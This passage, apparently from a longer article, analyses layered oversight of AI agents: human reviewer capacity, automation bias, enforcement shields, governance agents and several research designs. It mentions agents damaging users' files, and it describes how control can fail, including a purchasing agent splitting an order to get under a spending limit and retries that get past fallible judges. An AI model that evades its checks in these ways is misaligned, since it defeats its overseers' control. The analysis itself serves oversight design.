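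*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear; some reports fell into both groups. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. These numbers do not show how often agents cause damage, because only failures were reported.

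### How many agents one person can supervise

Even an attentive reviewer can handle only a limited number of agents. Researchers who study how people control robots call this number the fan-out. If an agent can work alone for a time *N*, and each intervention takes a time *I*, then roughly

fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1.

While one agent works alone, the person has time to attend to *N*/*I* others. If each purchasing agent works alone for 18 minutes (*N*) and then needs 2 minutes of review (*I*), one person can oversee 18/2 + 1 = 10 of them, which is the fan-out. This assumes the agents need attention at different times.

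Suppose a company has 40 such agents. Each raises a request every 20 minutes, or three an hour, so together they need

40 × 3 × 2 = 240 minutes of review an hour.

Four reviewers working without breaks supply exactly 240 minutes, so they are fully occupied even before requests peak. Because requests arrive irregularly, reviewers will sometimes be idle and cannot make up the lost time later. If the agents continue with other work while they wait for review, the backlog will tend to grow.

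A fifth reviewer makes a large difference. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 1.1 minutes with five reviewers and 17 seconds with six. But agents often raise requests for the same reason. If a corrupted price list makes all 40 agents ask for help at once, it adds 80 minutes of work. Five reviewers have 60 spare minutes between them each hour, so they would need about 80 minutes to catch up.

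Managers can have each person supervise more agents by making reviews shorter, but reviewers may then miss more errors. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. At that pace, one person could supervise about two agents if each decision took 33 seconds, as with Hossain and colleagues' best screen. With the short-description screen, where decisions took 16 seconds, one person could supervise nearly four, but volunteers who used it approved 55% of unsafe requests.

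### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that weak review can be worse than none. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can do this effectively, but the evidence suggests that they cannot.

Green argues that the rules then legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. He cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial-recognition match. The city's police chief attributed the arrest to poor detective work. In the company with 40 agents, the log would similarly record which reviewer approved a fraudulent payment, but not which manager allowed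 two minutes for each request.

Weak review can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, an action could lose €500,000 and has a 2% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors prevents an expected loss of €1,360 at a cost of €200. But a false sense of security can easily cancel this gain. If the company relies on the reviewer and accepts an agent that is wrong 3% of the time, the expected loss with review is €12,960, compared with €10,000 for the original agent without review.

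Green instead proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Private companies have no equivalent public review, but they can measure how often their reviewers miss errors before relying on human review.

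### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

One reply to Green is to ask people less often and only about actions that need their judgement. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to do this: a person can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or software can screen actions by risk and pass on only the doubtful ones. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026, resembles such screening. Its classifier blocks risky actions, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

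Anthropic's test is evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do, but not that people review the remaining requests more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They may be reading plans more closely, or just prefer a different approach. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

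Operators can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting test cases, which are harmless requests made to look dangerous. Anthropic's experiment shows that this measurement works. If one request in 50 is a test, reviewers for the 40 purchasing agents will see about 2.4 tests an hour and take less than five minutes to review them. Collecting 100 results would take about 42 hours. If reviewers stopped 14 of the 100, their true catch rate could be between about 8% and 22%.

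Planted cases might also make reviewers more careful, particularly if they learn straight away which ones they missed. Berger and colleagues' results on feedback make this plausible, but neither their analysis nor Anthropic's experiment tested it.

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the agent's answer. A manager could choose a supplier from the quotes first and then compare that choice with the agent's proposal. The measure in *Stuck on Suggestions* uses the same sequence and counts people who start with the right answer and then abandon it. Deciding first therefore cannot remove automation bias entirely, but it records when the agent changed someone's mind. Green also considers this remedy but doubts that better-designed oversight can solve the problem by itself. Deciding first also takes time. If reviews took four minutes instead of two, the 40 agents would keep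 eight reviewers fully occupied.

Reviewers' time and authority to refuse have the least direct evidence behind them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. It recommends that requests show whether the user can undo the action, which would help people decide which requests to spend time on. The annotation experiment with 2,784 participants suggests that refusing should take no more effort than approving. But none of the experiments described here varied reviewers' authority or the consequences of refusing. A company could test this by giving some reviewers protected time and a guarantee that nobody will penalise them for delays, then comparing how many planted cases each group stops.

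## How the layers work when combined

An enforcement layer, a governance agent and a human reviewer each miss some violations. Together they should miss fewer than any one of them alone, but how many fewer depends on which violations reach each of them.

### Counting what gets past all three

Suppose agents propose 1,000 violations. The shield stops 800, and the other 200 break rules that it cannot check. The governance agent examines those 200 and escalates 140 to a person. The reviewer catches 60% of the 140, which is 84, and approves the other 56. The agents therefore carry out

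60 + 56 = 116

violations, made up of 60 that nobody escalated and 56 that the reviewer approved.

A designer who has only the three miss rates (20%, 30% and 40%) might multiply them and expect 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 24. That would be right if the governance agent blocked its 140 outright and the reviewer then checked the remaining 60. Here the reviewer never sees those 60. If *m*ₛ, *m*_g and *m*ᵣ are the miss rates of the shield, the governance agent and the reviewer, the share of violations carried out is

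*m*ₛ · (*m*_g + (1 − *m*_g) · *m*ᵣ) = 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.116.

The governance agent escalates 140 of the 200 violations that get past the shield, so even a perfect reviewer would leave 60. If the governance agent escalated all 200 and the reviewer still caught 60% of them, 80 would remain. If it escalated 140 and the reviewer caught only 13.6% of those, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the agents would carry out about 181 of the 200.

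Designers also need to measure a later layer's miss rate on the violations that earlier layers let through. Suppose that in a test on all 1,000 violations, the governance agent detects 900, or 90%. It may have detected 760 of the 800 that the shield stops, but only 140 of the 200 that the shield lets through, or 70%. A designer who used the 90% figure would expect 20 violations to get past both layers, but 60 would.

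Every added layer also stops or delays some compliant actions. Suppose the agents propose 10,000 compliant actions. The shield wrongly blocks 1% of them, the governance agent escalates 5% of the rest, and the reviewer rejects 5% of those escalated. The system then stops about 125 compliant actions and delays another 470. The reviewer has to read 635 requests, of which 140 are violations.

### Dong's model of reinsurance decisions

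Dong's model, the Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process (R-CMASP), is a Markov game with several additions. Agents observe only part of the state, simulators of catastrophes and capital help to determine the next state, and rules limit which joint actions are admissible. The rules define a feasible set *F* of pairs (*s*, *a*), each consisting of a state and a joint action allowed in it. The agents' policies must satisfy

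Pr[(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) ∈ *F* for all *t*] = 1,

so they may never leave the feasible set. Within it, they try to increase a common reward for using capital efficiently, with deductions for concentrated risk, contradictions between agents and broken rules.

The agents exchange four types of message:

- State messages share facts, such as the terms of a contract.
- Proposal messages suggest a decision, such as a price.
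- Critique messages object to a proposal and ask for changes.
- Constraint messages state a limit that the decision must respect.

In one of Dong's examples, a reinsurer considers a contract covering wind and flood damage on a coast. It would pay for losses above $50 million, up to a limit of $100 million. One agent extracts the terms from the text, another simulates storms, and a third proposes a price. The capital agent replies with a constraint, because the company's solvency ratio would fall too low under stressed scenarios. The portfolio agent adds a critique about how much coastal property the company already covers. The pricing agent revises its proposal, and the capital and portfolio agents accept it. The governance agent then checks that the agents' results agree. If a contradiction or breach had remained, the human oversight agent would have written a summary for the underwriters.

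The message types distinguish objections that agents can argue about from limits they must meet. But in Dong's experiment, the capital, portfolio and governance agents enforce the feasible set as part of their own policies. Nothing outside the language models blocks an infeasible price, so the experiment has no enforcement layer in the sense used here.

### What Lemma 1 assumes

Dong proves in Lemma 1 that any set of policies can be modified to follow the rules. The modified policies keep every feasible joint action and replace each infeasible one with the closest feasible action. This resembles a shield that replaces unsafe actions, but the lemma assumes that a feasible substitute always exists, which shield synthesis has to establish.

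In the example of the car approaching a wall, suppose *F* contained every action that does not cause an immediate crash. The lemma's construction would then let the car speed up at distance 3 and speed 2, and at the next step there would be no feasible action to substitute. The designer can prevent this by including in *F* only actions that lead into the winning region, but someone has to compute that region first.

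A reinsurer can run out of feasible actions too. Suppose it has €120 million in capital, must hold at least €100 million, and loses €40 million in a storm. It then has €80 million and breaks the rule even if the agents decline every new treaty. A classical shield would have to limit the loss from every possible storm to €20 million, which could mean selling almost no storm cover. The company would probably accept a small risk of falling short instead, but that would break Dong's condition of staying feasible with probability 1.

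### The test with and without governance

Dong tested four systems on 500 synthetic treaties, with three random seeds. Each treaty came with an exact record of its terms, so she could measure how often a system misread them. The two multi-agent systems and the single agent all used the same language model.

| System | Price variance | Return on capital | Interpretation error | Human intervention |
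|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| One language-model agent | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Several agents, with governance | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Several agents, without governance | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Governance reduced interpretation error from 0.16 to 0.10. It also reduced human intervention from 0.27 to 0.18, which for 500 treaties would mean 90 escalations instead of 135. Without governance, the specialised agents misread treaties slightly more often than the single agent (0.16 against 0.14). The benefit for interpretation therefore seems to have come from governance, although Dong attributes part of the full system's accuracy to dividing the work among roles.

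She reports statistical significance only for the comparison between the full system and the single agent, so the effect of governance is less certain. She also removed the governance agent and the human oversight agent together, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered, or what triggered an escalation once the agent responsible for escalating was gone. All the policies were set by prompts rather than learned in the environment, and the treaties may lack the odd wording of real ones.

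Dong counts fewer escalations as better if quality is comparable. The governed system made fewer interpretation errors, which supports her reading. But a system can also escalate less because it overlooks more, and the results do not count mistakes in treaties that were not escalated. Those mistakes correspond to the 60 violations that never reached the reviewer in the calculation above. No human reviewed the escalated treaties, so the experiment gives no catch rate for the last layer.

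### The Alignment Flywheel

If a developer trains safety rules into an agent, correcting one unsafe behavior may require retraining the whole agent. To avoid this, Malomgré and Simoens's Flywheel separates the proposer, which drafts an action, from a safety oracle, which scores the draft. People or software agents can then correct the oracle without changing the proposer.

The two uncertainties from the hospital example are called prediction uncertainty, which the oracle outputs for its own score, and audit-coverage uncertainty, which the governance side adds. Audit-coverage uncertainty is meant to catch cases where the oracle's score is wrong but its prediction uncertainty is low.

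The paper has two versions of the enforcement rules. The general version holds a draft for audit if either prediction uncertainty or audit-coverage uncertainty reaches its threshold. The version for a simulated patient portal is more permissive about poor audit coverage. The examples below assume weak medical evidence, a minimum safety score of 0.4, and uncertainty thresholds of 0.5 for prediction and 0.6 for audit coverage.

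| Safety score | Prediction uncertainty | Audit-coverage uncertainty | General rules | Patient-portal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Block | Block |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.85 | Hold for audit | Escalate |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.85 | Hold for audit | Block |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | Hold for audit | Allow |

Audit-coverage uncertainty was designed for the case in the last row, where the oracle rates the reply safe with high confidence but auditors have hardly checked such replies. The portal still sends the reply, because it escalates for poor coverage only if the evidence is weak and the score is below 0.85. This avoids delaying routine messages but gives up some protection against mistakes the oracle makes with high confidence.

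To find such mistakes, a red team (people or agents who try to make the system fail) looks for drafts that the oracle confidently rates as safe but that may break a rule. Others verify the suspected failures, group similar ones and write a patch. A patch can correct scores, change thresholds or mark a class of cases as audited. It needs a valid signature and test results, and it must match the version it is meant to update. A release manager then installs it in stages and returns to the previous version if results get worse.

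### What the Flywheel's demonstrations tested

In one demonstration, Malomgré and Simoens patched a learned oracle that scored points in a cube and was supposed to give positive scores only near an expert's path. On a grid of 8,000 points, it initially gave positive scores to 783 points correctly and 4,927 wrongly. Each patch lowered the scores around a verified mistake, and a program narrowed or rejected patches that would have damaged the correct region. After 12 rounds, no mistakes remained on the grid and all 783 correct points still had positive scores. This shows that local patches can repair such an oracle without retraining, although Malomgré and Simoens claim no guarantee for points they did not sample. The demonstration had no proposer, so it did not test decisions about an agent's actions.

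The patient-portal demonstration did include those decisions. It used 15 synthetic messages with draft replies.

| Patches installed | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The three additional replies the system allowed were already going to a clinician, and the six it blocked were unsafe. But Malomgré and Simoens tested the patches on the same 15 cases each time, so the table doesn't show an error rate for new messages.

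Some patches were also crude. One added "stop taking" to a list of phrases that always trigger a block. It blocked a reply telling a patient to stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner. As described, it would also block "Do not stop taking warfarin without asking your doctor". Another kind of patch lowers audit-coverage uncertainty for a whole class of cases once the system has marked the class as audited. Escalations can therefore fall because of broad phrase lists and generous audit marks as well as better judgement.

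Malomgré and Simoens claim that the architecture runs, that its parts are replaceable, and that local patches can correct observed failures without retraining the proposer. They do not prove clinical validity, the safety of patches or the calibration of the uncertainties, and they leave open the questions of review costs, delays and attackers who adapt over time. The demonstrations also provide little evidence about signing and reversal. In the paper's sample patch, the signature field contains only "regression-verified", and neither demonstration reports a rollback.

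### Who decides and who can veto

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues) separates deciding what an agent may do from deciding what would best achieve its goal. A moral module applies explicit reasons, some of which take priority over others, and lists the permitted types of action. The original agent chooses a specific action, and a guard blocks any action that does not match a permitted type. A moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the reasons when the result is wrong.

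In the paper's example, a patient tells an AI therapist that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module's only relevant reason is to protect private data, including the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. The advisor objects and supplies a stronger reason, that a foreseeable risk of harm must be reported. If the therapist later tries to report the risk by calling a number that does not belong to an emergency service, the guard can stop the call.

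Qin and colleagues govern a single robot whose agent can only request skills, such as grasping an object. One check tests whether the skill is available in the current setting, and another can allow the request, deny it, escalate it or reduce the force and speed of the movement. A monitor can then interrupt the movement, and a person can take over.

| Design | What chooses the action | What can veto it | Who has the final say | What was tested |
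|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong | Specialised agents, by negotiation | Capital, portfolio and governance agents | Human experts | 500 synthetic treaties |
| Malomgré and Simoens | The proposer | The enforcement layer | Whoever approves the rules and patches | A grid of points and 15 synthetic messages |
| Jahn and colleagues | The original agent, among permitted types | The guard | The moral advisor | A worked example, with prototypes described elsewhere |
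| Qin and colleagues | The robot's agent | Checks before and during the action | A person, where the settings provide for one | 1,000 simulated trials |

Only Qin and colleagues compared their design with other safety systems. Checks before execution worked equally well in all the systems that had them, but only their design detected violations that arose during a movement. It also recovered from 90.7% of failures. They proved that no request can bypass the layer, because the robot has only one route to execution. But sending every request through the checks does not make the checks accurate, and the unauthorised actions that the layer missed presumably passed them.

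Qin and colleagues leave the case of several robots sharing resources to future work. In *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, Ramaswamy and Wang (2026) simulated an assembly cell with three robot arms over 10,000 episodes. Each robot has one of five "gears" that limit what it may do, and a separate set of four governance states determines how much autonomy the system has. Their system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline. This baseline is easy to beat, so the result is little evidence of how the system compares with other multi-robot monitors.

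### Parts updated at different times

Malomgré and Simoens argue that failures often arise where components meet, particularly when the components run different versions. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of €10,000, and each has its own copy of the enforcement layer. An update makes the layer count prices including 21% tax, but only one copy has received it. The old copy records an order as €5,000, although it will cost €6,050 with tax. The updated copy reads the €5,000 total and allows an order of €4,900 including tax. Each copy applies its rule correctly, but the agents overspend by €950.

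The Flywheel records which oracle version was used for each decision, and its monitors compare decisions across proposer versions. This helps people trace such a mistake afterwards. Preventing it here would require both copies to switch at the same time, or the shared record to show whether each amount includes tax.

Updating the task agent can weaken oversight even if the governance components stay the same. If the new model outputs 90% confidence where the old one output 75%, the temperature the governance agent uses to correct confidence scores no longer fits, and cases that used to reach a person may now proceed without human review. Operators should therefore test the new agent with the existing governance components before release, and apply stricter thresholds until they have enough outcomes to refit the temperature.

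Undoing an update has its own risks. The Flywheel releases patches in batches, so an operator who rolls back a batch because of one bad phrase block also removes every useful correction in it. Rolling back also does not recall any email that the new software allowed.

### Blocked agents that keep trying

Dong also proves that every negotiation can end in a feasible outcome with no open objections, assuming that it stops after a finite number of rounds. Her agents needed 6.8 rounds on average, but separate layers can impose incompatible requirements that keep agents negotiating indefinitely.

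Suppose a company needs a pump that costs €6,000. The enforcement layer blocks any single order above €5,000, so the purchasing agent splits the purchase into two orders. The governance agent objects that the split evades the limit, and the purchasing agent goes back to one order. No further attempt can satisfy both the enforcement layer and the governance agent, so someone has to grant an exception or decide against the pump.

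Repeated attempts also give a fallible check more chances to fail. If a judge misses each violating attempt with probability 0.05, independently of the others, there is a 14% chance that at least one of three attempts gets through. If five agents work on the same task and each makes three such attempts, the chance over all 15 is 54%. A limit on retries should therefore apply to the task as a whole, however many agents share it.

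Qin and colleagues set limits on retries, and the Flywheel opens an audit case when a draft has been blocked and revised too many times. Whoever receives the case should get all the rejected attempts, because the last one may look harmless on its own.

### Thresholds tuned separately

In the Flywheel, the oracle's vendor sets the threshold for prediction uncertainty, and the governance side sets the threshold for audit coverage. Each can change its threshold without considering the other's. The same can happen when different teams run a shield and a governance agent.

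In the calculation with 1,000 violations, suppose the shield team loosens its checks to reduce false blocks, expecting the governance agent to catch what gets through. The shield now stops 700 violations instead of 800. Suppose the governance team also wants to reduce the reviewers' workload, so it sets the agent to escalate 60% of the violations it receives instead of 70%. The governance agent then escalates 180 of the 300 violations that reach it and lets 120 through. The reviewers miss 40% of the 180, or 72, so the agents carry out 192 violations instead of 116.

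Each team made its own layer worse by only 10 percentage points, but together they raised the number of violations by about two-thirds. The governance team wanted to spare the reviewers, who now have 180 violations to read instead of 140. Teams can avoid this by choosing the thresholds together and judging them by how many violations get past the last layer and how many compliant actions the layers stop.

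### Which verdict prevails

Suppose the Flywheel's oracle confidently rates a reply as unsafe, but auditors have checked few replies like it. The general rules hold the reply for audit, while the patient-portal rules block it, because the two sets of rules apply the tests in different orders. An operator has to choose the order in advance. Letting a prohibition override any permission, as FORGE does, is a sensible default for agents that can wait.

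The order matters most when two duties conflict. In the therapy example, the patient may add, "please do not intervene". The moral module permits both reporting the risk and respecting the patient's wish, because nobody has ranked one reason above the other. Jahn and colleagues leave the choice to the original agent, which can consider how serious the danger is. But this gives the final decision to the part of the system that the module was supposed to govern. They mention that in a later version the advisor might settle disputes between components over how to interpret norms. It seems better to ask the advisor about conflicts between unranked reasons too, when it can answer in time, and to set a ranking beforehand for emergencies. Qin and colleagues avoid the question in their formal analysis by assuming that the rules never contradict one another.

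In a physical system, governance agents and reviewers can remove actions from the shield's list, but they must leave at least one that the system can take while they decide. If the car's shield permits only braking, and a governance agent holds that command because the speed reading might be wrong, the car hits the wall before a person can respond.
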